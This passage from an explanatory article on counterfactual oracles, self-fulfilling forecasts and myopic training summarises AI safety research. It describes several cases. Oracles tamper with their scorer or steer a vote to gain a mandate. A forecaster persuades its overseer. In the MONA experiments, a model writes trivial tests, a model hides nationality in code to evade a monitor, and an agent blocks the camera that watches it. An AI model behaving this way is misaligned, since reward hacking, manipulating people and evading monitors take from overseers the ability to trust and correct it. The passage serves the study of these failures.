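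Everitt and colleagues also drew the design as a diagram, with arrows showing what influences what. For the share-price forecaster, one arrow leads from its answer to the state of the world and another leads from there to its reward, so it can raise its reward by steering the price. For the counterfactual oracle, they draw the world twice, as a twin network. In one copy people read the answer and react to it, and in the other nobody reads it. The reward depends on the answer and on the unread copy, and no arrow leads from the answer into that copy. The missing arrow represents the step *E(F | E, o) = E(F | E)*. Everitt and colleagues note that such a model is accurate only if it has the causal relationships right, so the diagram alone does not show that a real oracle lacks this arrow.

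*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) shows that the design also works without a reward, using a program that only predicts the next item in a series of observations. The operators add a special symbol to the record whenever they erase a prediction, and they ask the program what would come next if that symbol had just appeared. They can also ask without the symbol and compare the two predictions. On the consent curve, the prediction with the symbol would be 0.45, and an accurate one without it would have to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The gap is a rough measure of how much the forecast could sway people, and the operators would know it before publishing anything.

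### Erasure in the model only

The oracle in Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) never has to hide an answer from its users. It learns a model of the real world, in which people read its answers, and then builds a second model in which they always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best match the outcome in the blank-screen world and displays that answer in the real one.

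The oracle has to predict how people would behave if they saw a blank screen instead of an answer, but its data only include cases where they saw an answer. Holtman describes Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures as a kind of exploration, in which a system occasionally does something unusual to find out what happens. As a partial substitute, he suggests using records of what people did after receiving an answer to an unrelated question. That answer told them nothing about the present question, so their behavior may show what they would do in front of a blank screen.

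This might work well for share prices, since on most days most companies are not the subject of any forecast. It is less convincing if people have come to expect a forecast on the topic, because its absence would then be news. Holtman's version also gives up the direct check that erasures provide. If the blank-screen model is wrong, no comparison between a hidden answer and a real outcome can reveal the mistake.

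### The cost of hiding answers

With real erasures, every scored answer is one that somebody wanted and did not get. At a rate of 1 per cent, the operators need about 10,000 questions to obtain 100 scored answers. At the rate in Christiano's example, they would need 10 million. Armstrong and O'Rourke's graph of the 26-company experiment has a mark at every 500th erased episode, and 500 erasures at a rate of 1 per cent would take about 50,000 questions. At the same rate, an oracle that answered one question a month would take more than eight years, on average, to produce its first scored answer.

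The operators can raise the rate, but then they withhold more answers. How much that matters depends on the question. An investor can usually tolerate missing one forecast in a hundred, but a city could suffer serious harm if the withheld forecast was its only warning of a flood.

Sometimes people must do a lot of work to score an erased answer. Armstrong held a contest for good questions to ask an oracle. He reports in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* that the best entries for the counterfactual design asked what people would achieve if they did some difficult task themselves. After an erasure, people have to do the task, because otherwise there is nothing to compare the answer with. If a team needs a year to solve a problem, each erasure takes a year of the team's time, and each answer that people get to read may save them a year.

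### Patients without a risk score

Statisticians have studied this trade-off in detail for medical risk scores. British doctors use QRISK3 to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and they may prescribe statins if the risk is high. When the drugs work, fewer of these patients fall ill. If the developers later refit the score to the new records, it will underestimate the risk to similar patients, because the records include the benefit of treatments that doctors prescribed because of the old score.

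*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that doctors receive no risk score for a randomly chosen group of patients, called a holdout set, and that developers refit the model to this group alone. These patients still get ordinary care. The purpose is only to keep the score from distorting the data, not to prevent deliberate manipulation by the model, but the method is the same as erasure because it recovers what happens when nobody acts on the forecast.

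One alternative is to keep refitting the score until it correctly predicts the results of its own use. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues explain why this fixed point can be a bad guide. Suppose a patient's risk is 50 per cent without treatment and 10 per cent with full treatment. The score might settle at 30 per cent because that score prompts a mild treatment that leaves the risk at 30 per cent. The score is then accurate, but it makes the patient seem less in need of treatment than he is.

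They also warn that developers cannot simply use the records of patients who received a score and then went untreated. Doctors presumably had reasons not to treat those patients, so the patients are not a fair sample. An oracle's operators would face the same problem if they tried to avoid erasures by scoring only the published forecasts that people seemed to ignore.

To choose the size of the group, let *N* be the total number of patients and *n* the number in the holdout set. If *k₁* is the average cost of a patient without a score, and *k₂(n)* the average cost of a patient whose score comes from a model trained on *n* others, the total is

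*k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)*.

A larger holdout set makes the model better for everyone else, with diminishing returns, but leaves more people without its help. Under fairly mild conditions, a single size best balances these two effects. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the large side, because total losses can rise much faster when the set is too small than when it is too large.

They also compare the method with its rivals as populations grow. They assume that true risks drift over time and that a model's error is inversely proportional to the number of patients it learns from. With a holdout set of suitable size and frequent enough refitting, the total loss relative to a perfect risk score can grow as slowly as *N* to the power 2/3, where *N* is the population size, so a population 1,000 times as large has only about 100 times the loss. If developers never update the model, or refit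 it to patients whose doctors have already used it, the loss grows at least in proportion to *N*.

The worked example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. A score based on early scans helps doctors decide which women should take aspirin to prevent it. In a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year, and with the score updated every five years, about 400,000 women pass through each cycle. The best holdout set contains 10,271 women by one estimation method (90 per cent confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438) and 13,313 by another, or around 3 per cent of the total. Both methods give about 8,170 expected cases over the five years.

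These figures imply that roughly 15 to 35 women in the holdout set would develop pre-eclampsia who would have avoided it if their doctors had seen a score. Among the other women, the score would prevent about 600 to 1,200 cases, compared with having no score. The ranges are wide because the example gives two different values for the risk under ordinary care. There is also a discrepancy in the effect of aspirin, which cuts a woman's risk to 37 per cent of what it was in the formula but to 63 per cent in the accompanying text. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also had to use synthetic data for the learning curve because they did not have the original records. The example is therefore better evidence that a holdout set can be small than that 10,271 is the right size.

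Women in the hold-out set go without scores so that others can benefit. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to choose the patients in such a set. A simple random sample gives the best data but requires not asking patients' permission. Volunteers give permission, but they differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may serve everyone else badly. Choosing whole hospitals or districts at random lets each doctor treat all patients alike, but it makes a patient's care depend on where they live. If missing a score could seriously harm a patient, Chislett and colleagues doubt that even the patient's consent would justify withholding it.

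They still favour holdout sets in general, because a badly updated model can harm every later patient. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues make the same argument, but accept that where leaving even one person without a score is intolerable, people will have to put up with worse scores.

A health service can withhold scores from 3 per cent of patients and still help the other 97 per cent, because each patient is a separate case. With a national vote, the operators must either hide the forecast from the whole country or release it and have nothing to score. If there were one vote a year and an erasure rate of 1 per cent, the first scored forecast would come after a century on average, so the oracle would have to learn almost everything it needed from other questions.

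## How influence returns when forecasts are hidden

A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to steer the outcome as long as an erased answer cannot affect it. But erasure hides only one answer. People can often get the same information from another oracle or by rewording the question, and the outcome then happens in a world where people have read a forecast. The oracle might also find a way to influence the machine that scores it.

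### Asking again after an erasure

People who wanted a forecast and didn't get one will be tempted to ask again, which Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid. Suppose there are two oracles, with erasure events *E₁* and *E₂*. The operators want the first oracle to report *E(F | E₁, E₂)*, the expected outcome when nobody reads either answer. But its reward depends only on *E₁*, so its best answer is *E(F | E₁)*. If the operators always consult the second oracle after *E₁*, people have usually read the second oracle's forecast in the cases that determine the first oracle's reward.

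On the consent curve, 45 per cent of people accept if nobody reads a forecast, so the second oracle, which has no successor, answers 0.45. With an erasure rate of 1 per cent, people read that answer 99 of every 100 times the second oracle is used, and 37.5 per cent then accept. The first oracle's best answer is therefore about 0.376. It has to answer before the draw, so it gives this answer every time, and when people read it only about 24 per cent accept. The operators use the second oracle for only 1 question in 100, but its presence changes the forecast that people read for the other 99.

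The problem is worse if the operators keep asking until an answer gets through. Someone then always reads a forecast, so the unread baseline no longer affects any oracle's reward. An oracle that expects its successors to announce 0.8 also does best by announcing 0.8, because 80 per cent will accept once people read a successor's answer. The same holds for 0.2 and 0.5. All three self-fulfilling forecasts are possible again, including the one that produces a mandate, even though no oracle gains by steering the outcome.

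*Contest* (2019), Armstrong's announcement of his contest for oracle questions, generally barred entrants from using other oracles on the same problem. Anyone who wanted to run several had to justify it.

### Linked questions

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein expect operators to break such a rule accidentally. Operators want an answer to every question, so they will probably ask an erased question again in different words or split it into parts. If two questions are logically linked in any way, the answer to one can reveal the hidden answer to the other.

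For example, suppose the operators ask what share of people would accept the system's rule, and also what share would refuse it. Anyone who reads that 55 per cent would refuse can work out the hidden answer to the first question. If separate draws hide each answer 1 per cent of the time, people can read the second answer in 99 per cent of the cases that count for the first. For the two answers to agree with each other and with what happens, the forecast of acceptance has to satisfy

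*p = 0.99g(p) + 0.01 × 0.45*.

The solutions are about 0.203, 0.500 and 0.795. Each is within half a percentage point of a fixed point of the consent curve, so the erasures have almost no effect.

If the oracle maximizes its total score on both questions, it can also gain by steering. When a draw hides the first answer but not the second, the second answer can make people more predictable and so improve the first one's score. Under the quadratic rule, the best forecast of acceptance is then about 0.06 or 0.94, close to the 0.05 and 0.95 that ordinary scoring rewards. A myopic oracle, which maximizes only the score of its present answer, has no such incentive, but it can still end up at one of the three solutions.

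One repair is to use a single random draw for all linked questions. People then read either every answer or none, and the best forecast is 0.45 again. Training works as before, except that the operators hide more answers at once. Armstrong and O'Rourke's format already allows many questions under one draw. Deciding which questions are linked is harder. A forecast of next month's share price for the company that built the system might reveal a lot about how many people will accept its rule. The safest policy is to hide all forecasts together, but then nobody gets any forecast while the erasure lasts.

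A shared draw doesn't stop someone from asking a linked question next week. Commenters on *Contest* proposed that when an erasure hides a forecast for *N* days ahead, everyone should stop using oracles for *N* days. Because erasures are rare, "erasure insurance" could compensate the clients who have to wait.

The share of time an oracle spends paused depends on how far ahead it forecasts. At an erasure rate of 1 per cent, an oracle that answers once a day runs for an average of 100 days before an erasure. It would be paused about 23 per cent of the time if it forecast 30 days ahead, and 78 per cent if it forecast a year ahead. If 50 organisations made separate daily draws for 30-day forecasts and all paused whenever one of them did, they would be paused more than 90 per cent of the time. To make the pauses tolerable, they would need to share the draw as well as the pauses.

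### Oracles that read each other

An organisation cannot control what its competitors ask their oracles. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. OpenAI's oracle forecasts what will happen if nobody reads its own answer, but the forecast must still account for people reading the answer from DeepMind's oracle. DeepMind's oracle is in the same position. If one oracle announces *p*, the other's best answer is *g(p)*, and the first oracle's best answer then changes to *g(g(p))*.

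Suppose two organisations, A and B, take turns forecasting acceptance on the consent curve. A goes first, B forecasts what will happen once people have read A's forecast, A responds to B's forecast, and so on.

| Round | Forecaster | If A starts at 0.45 | If A starts at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 1 | B | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 2 | A | 0.244 | 0.756 |
| 3 | B | 0.211 | 0.789 |
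| 4 | A | 0.203 | 0.797 |
| 5 | B | 0.201 | 0.799 |

Although each oracle ignores its own influence, the two together reach a self-fulfilling forecast, and the starting point determines whether there is a mandate. This can happen even if the organisations don't publish every round, because each oracle might work through the sequence privately while predicting the other's forecast.

Hudson and Treutlein claim that such a pair can settle only at a fixed point. That is true on the consent curve, where a higher forecast never lowers acceptance, but not when people react against forecasts. Suppose a share *1 − p* of drivers takes a road after reading a forecast of *p*. One oracle can announce 0.9 and the other 0.1, and each correctly forecasts what drivers would do after reading only the other's answer.

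The forecasts may also never settle. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) studied several learners that try to predict the same outcome while influencing it. They proved that under certain conditions the learners reach a stable and optimal state, but that their predictions can become unstable and eventually chaotic if they update too aggressively. Their model doesn't include erasures, so it doesn't directly test counterfactual oracles, but their results make it risky to assume that several oracles would settle.

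Erasure training won't correct this if each organisation makes its own random draw, because A's oracle learns mostly from cases in which people could still read B's forecast. A commenter on Dai's post suggested that organisations use the same random number generator in the same way. This is technically simple, but competitors would have to agree to go without forecasts at the same moments. A trading firm that secretly broke the agreement would then have the only forecast in the market.

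### Worlds without oracles

An oracle could instead forecast a world in which it doesn't exist. But as Hudson and Treutlein point out, people in that world would still want an answer and might build a replacement. The replacement would forecast a world without itself, where people might build another, and the chain could continue until it reached a fixed point.

Something similar happens if several of these oracles already exist. Each of *n* oracles forecasts a world that contains the other *n − 1*. On the consent curve, a single oracle would answer 0.45, each of two would answer 0.375, each of three 0.244, and each of four 0.211. These numbers match the first column of forecasts above.

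The oracles don't have to answer the same question. The online discussion *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes one oracle that forecasts share prices and another that forecasts crop yields. Each simulates a world without itself but with the other, so each one's answer can depend on what the other's answer would cause. Making the oracles myopic doesn't help, because neither is trying to influence anything. The commenter who raised this suggests that each oracle assume its own algorithm outputs "Null" wherever it runs, which would leave the other oracle alone in the simulated world. An oracle would have to find every process that predicts its answer and delete that process's output, and the commenter admits that what counts as a computation may be hard to define.

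Hudson and Treutlein conclude that avoiding these interactions requires forecasting a counterfactual world where oracles do not and cannot exist. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to do this. Operators can hide an answer at random, but they can't randomly make oracles impossible and then record what happens. It is also unclear what the world should exclude, since many ordinary computer systems make predictions and people can create asset bubbles without machines. The further this world is from ours, the less useful the answers become. Hudson and Treutlein think a world without AI might still produce useful research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI.

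A world in which oracles exist but nobody can read them would be closer to ours. Operators know how to train for that world, provided they all take part, because a random draw shared by every oracle can briefly hide all the forecasts at once.

Hudson and Treutlein also suggest having the oracle forecast what would happen if people read, instead of its own answer, the answer of a simple stand-in that always gives the same probabilities. This gives the oracle one definite question and no fixed point to search for. They warn that the oracle must not control the choice of stand-in, but think specifying one could be quite easy.

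The consent curve suggests that choosing a good stand-in is harder. If the stand-in's answer is 0.3, the oracle answers 0.225, and if it is 0.7, the oracle answers 0.775. Whoever chooses the stand-in therefore decides whether the oracle forecasts a majority. Training seems possible in principle. When the draw hides the real oracle's answer, the operators could publish the stand-in's answer and score the hidden one against the result. But they would have to deceive people into believing that the published number came from the real oracle.

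*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) instead proposes a predictor whose forecasts people do read. The predictor treats each published forecast as an intervention in the world. If several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, a separate program chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. If none would be, it looks for the forecast closest to the outcome that publishing it would produce. The choice between 0.2 and 0.8 on the consent curve remains, but someone has to justify it.

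### Tampering with the score

Armstrong and O'Rourke claim that their design is safe only if the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic system that scores it. Dai at first thought this would be easy to ensure, because the scorer only measures the distance between a stored answer and a label. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the scorer is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, so the oracle might be able to affect it. Making the scorer hard to hack doesn't remove the oracle's incentive to manipulate it, just as locking a dangerous system in a box doesn't remove its incentive to escape.

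Dai changed his mind. He distinguished the actual loss, the true distance between the answer and the label, from the computed loss, the number the machine outputs. A model that minimises the computed loss will tamper with the machine if it gets the chance, unlike one that minimises the actual loss. The two behave identically until the first one tampers, so developers cannot tell from their scores which one they have trained. Even a model that minimises the actual loss might try to change the label. Dai concluded that developers need "a rather unnatural kind of agent", one that acts as if it had no influence on the label even when it does.

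Another commenter replied that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks by many small corrections, would not favour tampering. The commenter agreed, however, that a model that tampered successfully and gave itself a perfect score would receive no more corrections, so training could not fix it.

The opportunity for tampering also depends on the kind of answer. A numerical forecast can be scored by a program that subtracts one number from another, which offers little to attack. But one entrant in *Contest* proposed asking an oracle to predict the best future posts on the Alignment Forum and having a machine-learning model judge how closely the predictions resembled the real posts. The entrant acknowledged that an answer might be able to attack an insecure judge, and that the operators might then need a simpler measure.

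Even a secure scorer relies on a record of what happened, and someone else may take control of that record before the scoring. Dai worries that an oracle might foresee a hostile government or AI system taking control of its reward. The oracle's best answer could then be whatever the future controller would reward, possibly one that helps the controller gain power. Hiding the answer does not prevent this, because the controller can alter the record after an erasure.

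Commenters on the contest pointed out that the controller would have to be willing to make a sacrifice that doesn't help it in its own world. It would be rewarding the oracle in a world where nobody had read its answer, to benefit a counterpart in a world where people had. One commenter thought the danger was still great enough that people should not use oracles that give long, detailed answers. Another found this too categorical, since such oracles might sometimes be the best option available. Shorter forecasts would give a controller less time to take over, and pauses after erasures would stop influence from passing back through a chain of oracles.

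### Forecasting one world and influencing another

Even if the operators stop all these leaks and secure the scorer, Hudson and Treutlein point out that an oracle can still forecast a world in which nobody reads its answer while using that answer to affect the real world. They compare it to a person asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The person knows the fight is fictional, but may still choose an answer to impress friends.

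An oracle is consequence-blind if it chooses its answer without considering any effect the answer may have. A counterfactual oracle may or may not meet this definition, and Hudson and Treutlein argue that it is safer only to the extent that it does.

The difference could be hard to detect. On the consent curve, the honest counterfactual answer is 0.45. If the oracle forecasts 0.51 instead, 52.5 per cent of people accept, a majority. If each score depends on one person's yes or no, the operators would need roughly 1,100 scored answers to separate the two forecasts by two standard errors. At an erasure rate of 1 per cent, they would have to ask about 110,000 comparable questions to get that many.

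An oracle can also be consequence-blind without being counterfactual. It might forecast the real world, including the computer it runs on, without identifying that computer as the source of its own answer. It would have no plan to steer anyone, but it might predict the computer's answer by simulating a copy of itself, which simulates another copy, until it reaches a fixed point. Hudson and Treutlein think this could be safer than an oracle that picks a fixed point to serve a goal, but it still worries them because nobody knows which fixed point would emerge.

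One way to build a counterfactual oracle is to give it a counterfactual objective. The oracle models the real world, where people read its answers, but its goal is to forecast an imagined world where nobody reads them. Erasure training is meant to produce this kind of oracle, as is the simplest counterfactual question Heitzig discusses, which asks how likely an event is if the answer is deleted.

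An oracle with a counterfactual world model believes it is forecasting the real world but doesn't know that anyone will read its answers. Hudson and Treutlein consider this safer, because an oracle that is unaware of its influence can't plan to use it. Such an oracle is also much harder to build. Developers would have to find and remove its knowledge of its own role, which might make its forecasts worse, or keep every clue to that role out of its training data. Hudson and Treutlein suggest that knowing machines can make predictions might be clue enough. The questions put to the oracle would be another clue, since people rarely ask something unless they want to know the answer.

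## Myopic targets and training that ignores consequences

Operators who hide forecasts sometimes can't use them, and hiding them doesn't work if people can get the same information elsewhere. The alternative is to let people read every answer but train the forecaster so that it gets no reward for influencing them.

### One answer at a time

A myopic forecaster optimises only the score of its present answer. Hudson and Treutlein treat each forecast and its outcome as one episode, and a myopic oracle ignores every other episode. They contrast it with oracles that optimise their total score over all the questions they will ever answer. Such an oracle does best with a rapid stream of easy questions if it maximises total accuracy, and with no further questions if it minimises total error. Either kind can gain by giving a worse answer now if that changes what people ask later. A counterfactual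 oracle can do the same by distorting its forecast of a world without readers to get easier questions in the real one.

Myopia removes a forecaster's reward for making later questions easier, but not its reward for steering the present outcome. On the consent curve, a forecaster scored on one person's reply does equally well by announcing 5 per cent or 95 per cent. If a system in power would receive a hundred routine questions a day, a non-myopic forecaster has a reason to announce 95 per cent, and a myopic one does not. But the myopic forecaster still scores better with either of these false reports than with an honest 20 or 80 per cent, because they make the present outcome more predictable.

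When the outcome is far off, an oracle could also use its later answers to make an earlier forecast come true. If the vote is a month away and people consult the oracle every day until then, it has 30 later answers with which to do this. It has an incentive to do so if it maximises the score it eventually receives, but not if it maximises the score it expects when it answers. Hudson and Treutlein point out that both kinds of oracle do equally well on historical data, where later answers can't affect the outcome.

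They also think an oracle might learn to report the probabilities it believes instead of maximising its score, because on historical data this scores just as well and takes fewer calculations. Such an oracle would not exaggerate, but it would have no preference between 20 and 80 per cent, so something else would have to determine which it reported.

Hudson and Treutlein conjecture that self-fulfilling forecasts will tend to look good to their readers, because people who foresee a bad result usually act differently and so prevent it. They give the exception of a falling market, where it can make sense for each investor to sell because the others will. Similarly, when voters want to be on the winning side, 80% of them may accept a ruler mainly because each expects the others to.

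### Treating the outcome as fixed

Under the quadratic rule, the slope of the expected loss has one term for the forecast's accuracy and one for its influence on people:

*2(p − g(p)) − 2g′(p)(p − ½)*.

A stop-gradient makes the training software treat a quantity as a constant when it calculates how to adjust the system. If developers put a stop-gradient on the outcome's probability, the second term disappears.

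At a forecast of 0.8 on the consent curve, the first term is zero and the second is −0.15, so a learner that follows the full slope keeps raising its forecast until it reaches 0.95. A learner with a stop-gradient stays at 0.8, because 0.8 is a fixed point, where *p = g(p)*. Treutlein and Hudson prove in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that such a learner settles only at fixed points under every strictly proper scoring rule. A forecast *p* is a fixed point exactly when no other forecast would score better if the outcome's probability stayed at *g(p)*.

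Ordinary training often includes a stop-gradient without anyone adding one. The system announces *p*, somebody records the outcome *y*, and the software computes the slope of *(p − y)²* treating *y* as a constant, which gives *2(p − y)*. The average of *y* is *g(p)*, so the average update follows only the first term.

Developers can also retrain in rounds. They publish a forecast, wait for the result, fit the next forecast to that result and publish again. Each forecast is then *g* applied to the previous one. Starting from the unread baseline of 0.45, the forecasts are 0.375, 0.244, 0.211, 0.203 and so on, approaching 0.2. Two organisations with counterfactual oracles produced the same sequence by responding to each other, but here a single forecaster produces it by responding to its own earlier forecasts.

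Treutlein and Hudson note that such a sequence reaches a fixed point from any start if people always react less than one for one. Otherwise, it still reaches a fixed point if it starts close enough and the slope there is between −1 and 1. On the consent curve, the slope is within that range at 0.2 and 0.8 but not at 0.5. Small updates converge in more cases than full retraining because they need only a slope below 1. With the drivers who react against forecasts, retraining from 0.9 alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 forever, while small updates settle at 0.5.

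Something similar could happen inside an oracle that has learned only from history. It may have learned to match its forecasts to its beliefs without learning to steer, because steering cannot change past records and so brings no gain. Treutlein and Hudson describe the result as a game between two parts of the oracle. One part picks the forecast that matches the current belief, and the other updates the belief to include the forecast's effect. The fixed points are the only points where neither part would change its move.

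They prefer such oracles to ones that maximise their score, since the answers are honest and no goal determines which fixed point emerges. But they consider it safest to ask only about things an oracle cannot influence. On the consent curve, the starting point determines the result, even though nobody chooses that result and the system has no incentive to influence anyone. If operators first train the system on the years before it published anything, its forecast starts at 0.45 and ends near 0.2. If an early error makes its first public forecast 0.55, the same training moves the forecast to 0.8 and gives the system a mandate.

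A small change in training can restore the deleted term. For example, developers might have the system try forecasts at random and record the average score for each. Those averages include the forecasts' effect on people, so on the consent curve the best-scoring forecasts would be 0.05 and 0.95. Some reinforcement-learning methods work similarly.

### Selection that brings the incentive back

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran the early experiments on this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own data. An incentive is hidden if the system could improve its performance by causing such a change, but its training method does not lead it to do so. Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tests to find out which methods keep the incentive hidden.

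In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. The false prediction raises the expected squared error by at least 0.25 in the current round but lowers it in the next.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

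| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A myopic learner should therefore defect every time, even though cooperating would earn more in the long run.

With ordinary training, the learners almost never pursued the hidden incentive. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still myopic, but large populations often failed both tests. The procedure copied learners that had cooperated earlier because they were receiving the benefits of that cooperation when it compared scores.

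Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each move, failed the second test without any such selection. In three runs out of five, a learner set to value only the present reward cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between the learner's successive moves. Because it mostly repeats itself, cooperation usually follows cooperation and earns 0, while defection usually follows defection and earns −0.5. Cooperation can then seem about as good as defection, even though defecting would earn more whichever move came before.

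Hudson and Treutlein worry that a sophisticated oracle could reason its way to the same behaviour. It might take its own choice as evidence of what its earlier and later copies choose. If every copy gives up a little accuracy to make the others' questions easier, each can end up more accurate than if none did, even though each cares only about its own answer. They add that current methods can neither guarantee nor evaluate myopia.

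Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits whichever learner comes next. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly normal levels in both tests, though cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some runs with ten learners and selection after every step.

It did not work well in their third experiment, a simulated news service. The system predicted which kind of article each user would click on. Showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and they came back more often if they liked what they saw. Across 20 pairs of runs, population-based training made the system accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Among systems with more than 60 per cent accuracy, those from population-based training changed users' interests more than ordinary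 ones of equal accuracy, while below that level they changed them less.

Krueger and colleagues used toy environments and built the opportunity for influence into all of them. Their results show that a harmless-looking change in training can bring out an incentive, but give little evidence of how often this happens in commercial systems. A company could easily make such a change by accident. Suppose it tries several versions of a forecaster in different cities, each with voters like those on the consent curve, and keeps the version with the best record. A version that announces 95 per cent scores better than an honest one that announces 80 per cent, so the company would tend to keep the dishonest version, even if it had trained every version with a stop-gradient.

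### Approval in place of outcomes

Myopic training has an obvious cost for systems that take many actions in a row, because useful plans often pay off late. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, offer a way to keep some foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary reinforcement-learning system learns to maximise its present reward plus all its later ones. Under MONA, each action *a* in a situation *s* earns

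*r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)*,

and training takes no account of later rewards. Here *r_I* is the immediate reward and *r_A* is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can spend a long time on this judgement, but must not base it on what actually happened after the action.

Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent plans in which an early step makes a later reward easier to get. They tested three cases:

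- A language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Its tests earn a reward for being correct, but not for being thorough, so it can write trivial ones that any program would pass.
- A language model rewrites a loan application and then decides on it. Nationality predicts repayment, and a monitor looks for mentions of it, but the model can pass the information on in code.
- A simple agent in a grid world should score with one block, but it can score twice if it first blocks the camera that watches it.

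The language-model tasks had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the unwanted plan in all three cases, and MONA did not. In the programming task, over ten runs of each method, programs from ordinary training received a high measured reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA's programs received less measured reward but were much better. Farquhar and colleagues also found that noisy approval can still work well, and that the unwanted plans can return if approval depends on outcomes.

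This is stronger evidence than the prisoner's dilemma that myopic optimisation can change what a language model learns, but it concerns plans with several steps. A published forecast of consent can change the vote in a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not solve single-step problems. They prove that a MONA system has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but does have an incentive to influence the present approval. If an overseer graded a forecast of consent before the vote, the forecaster would gain by persuading the overseer. The operators could instead score the forecast against the result of the vote, but MONA forbids that kind of feedback.

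MONA also reduces performance, because a system that learns only plans its overseer understands will miss good plans that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues developed it for future systems whose plans people can no longer check. They do not recommend it for today's systems, where they consider the risks limited.

### The Scientist AI predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, applies the same principle to a whole training process. The proposed system, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor *Q* that estimates how probable a statement is, given other statements. Bengio and colleagues call *Q* disinterested because the consequences of its predictions should not influence what it predicts.

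Training starts from a fixed dataset, *D_n*, and a prior, *P₀*, which gives a probability to every possible account of the world. Accounts that explain the data well gain probability and the others lose it, which produces the posterior, *P_n = P₀(· | D_n)*. The predictor's loss is zero only if all its answers match the posterior. The results of a deployed forecast never enter the training run that produced the forecaster, though developers may add them to the dataset for a later run as ordinary records.

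The dataset records each claim as something that someone said. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The dataset records that the company said so on a certain date, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the product is safe. A predictor trained on raw text might imitate people's statements, goals and deceptions. With claims recorded this way, it should treat the text as evidence about the people who wrote it. In the consent example, a survey reply of "I accept" would show that somebody gave that reply, and whether the person really accepts would remain a separate question.

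The predictor also has to treat its own published answers as interventions. Learning that a well-informed system has announced 80 per cent gives you some evidence that support was already high, but if you set the announcement to 80 per cent yourself, you gain no evidence about earlier support, though the announcement may still change what people do next. Statisticians write *do(·)* for setting a value in this way. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to answer questions such as "How many would accept if we announced 80 per cent?" and to let the announcement change only its estimates of later events. Its answers to such questions trace out the reaction curve.

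This should prevent the slide that plain retraining produces. After the first round, a plainly retrained forecaster learns that 37.5 per cent accepted, but not that they had just read a forecast of 45 per cent. The Scientist AI's records would contain both facts, so a later run could learn that the forecast led to the result. But a few such records give only a few points on the curve. If every published forecast has been below 40 per cent, the data contain no direct evidence of the steep part in the middle. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases of self-fulfilling forecasts to the dataset, which might teach the predictor the general pattern but not how strongly a particular country's voters would react.

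### Written criteria for the choice of forecast

Once the predictor knows the curve, the program around it, called the scaffold, looks for a forecast *q* that satisfies

*q = Q(y | x, do(announce q))*.

On the consent curve, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 all satisfy the equation, so the scaffold has to choose among them using its audited criteria. It may compare how closely each candidate satisfies the equation, how well calibrated the predictor is on its fixed data, or how likely each candidate is to lead to a harm the designers have named.

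The first two criteria cannot distinguish between the three forecasts, because all three satisfy the equation exactly and come from the same predictor. The choice therefore depends on the list of harms. If the designers listed "the system gains a mandate that it would not have had without its forecast", the scaffold will publish 0.2. If they listed "the country has no effective government", it may publish 0.8. The designers' wording thus decides who governs, much as the choice of an exponential scoring rule did earlier. But people can read the wording and object to it before the vote, which they cannot do with a preference hidden in a neural network. Heitzig's set-valued oracle is an alternative way to handle this choice.

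The scaffold can also withhold a forecast. It uses the predictor to estimate how much publication would raise the log-odds of a listed harm (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of its absence), compared with saying nothing. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the scaffold withholds the forecast. Bengio and colleagues point out that many small increases, each acceptable alone, might add up. For example, a forecast that raises the log-odds by 0.05 takes a harm from 1 per cent to about 1.05 per cent. A hundred such forecasts would take it to 60 per cent if their effects simply added. The designers therefore need a separate limit for the whole period of use, and a reason to think that even an ideal predictor would stay within it.

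### A formal test for indifference to the future

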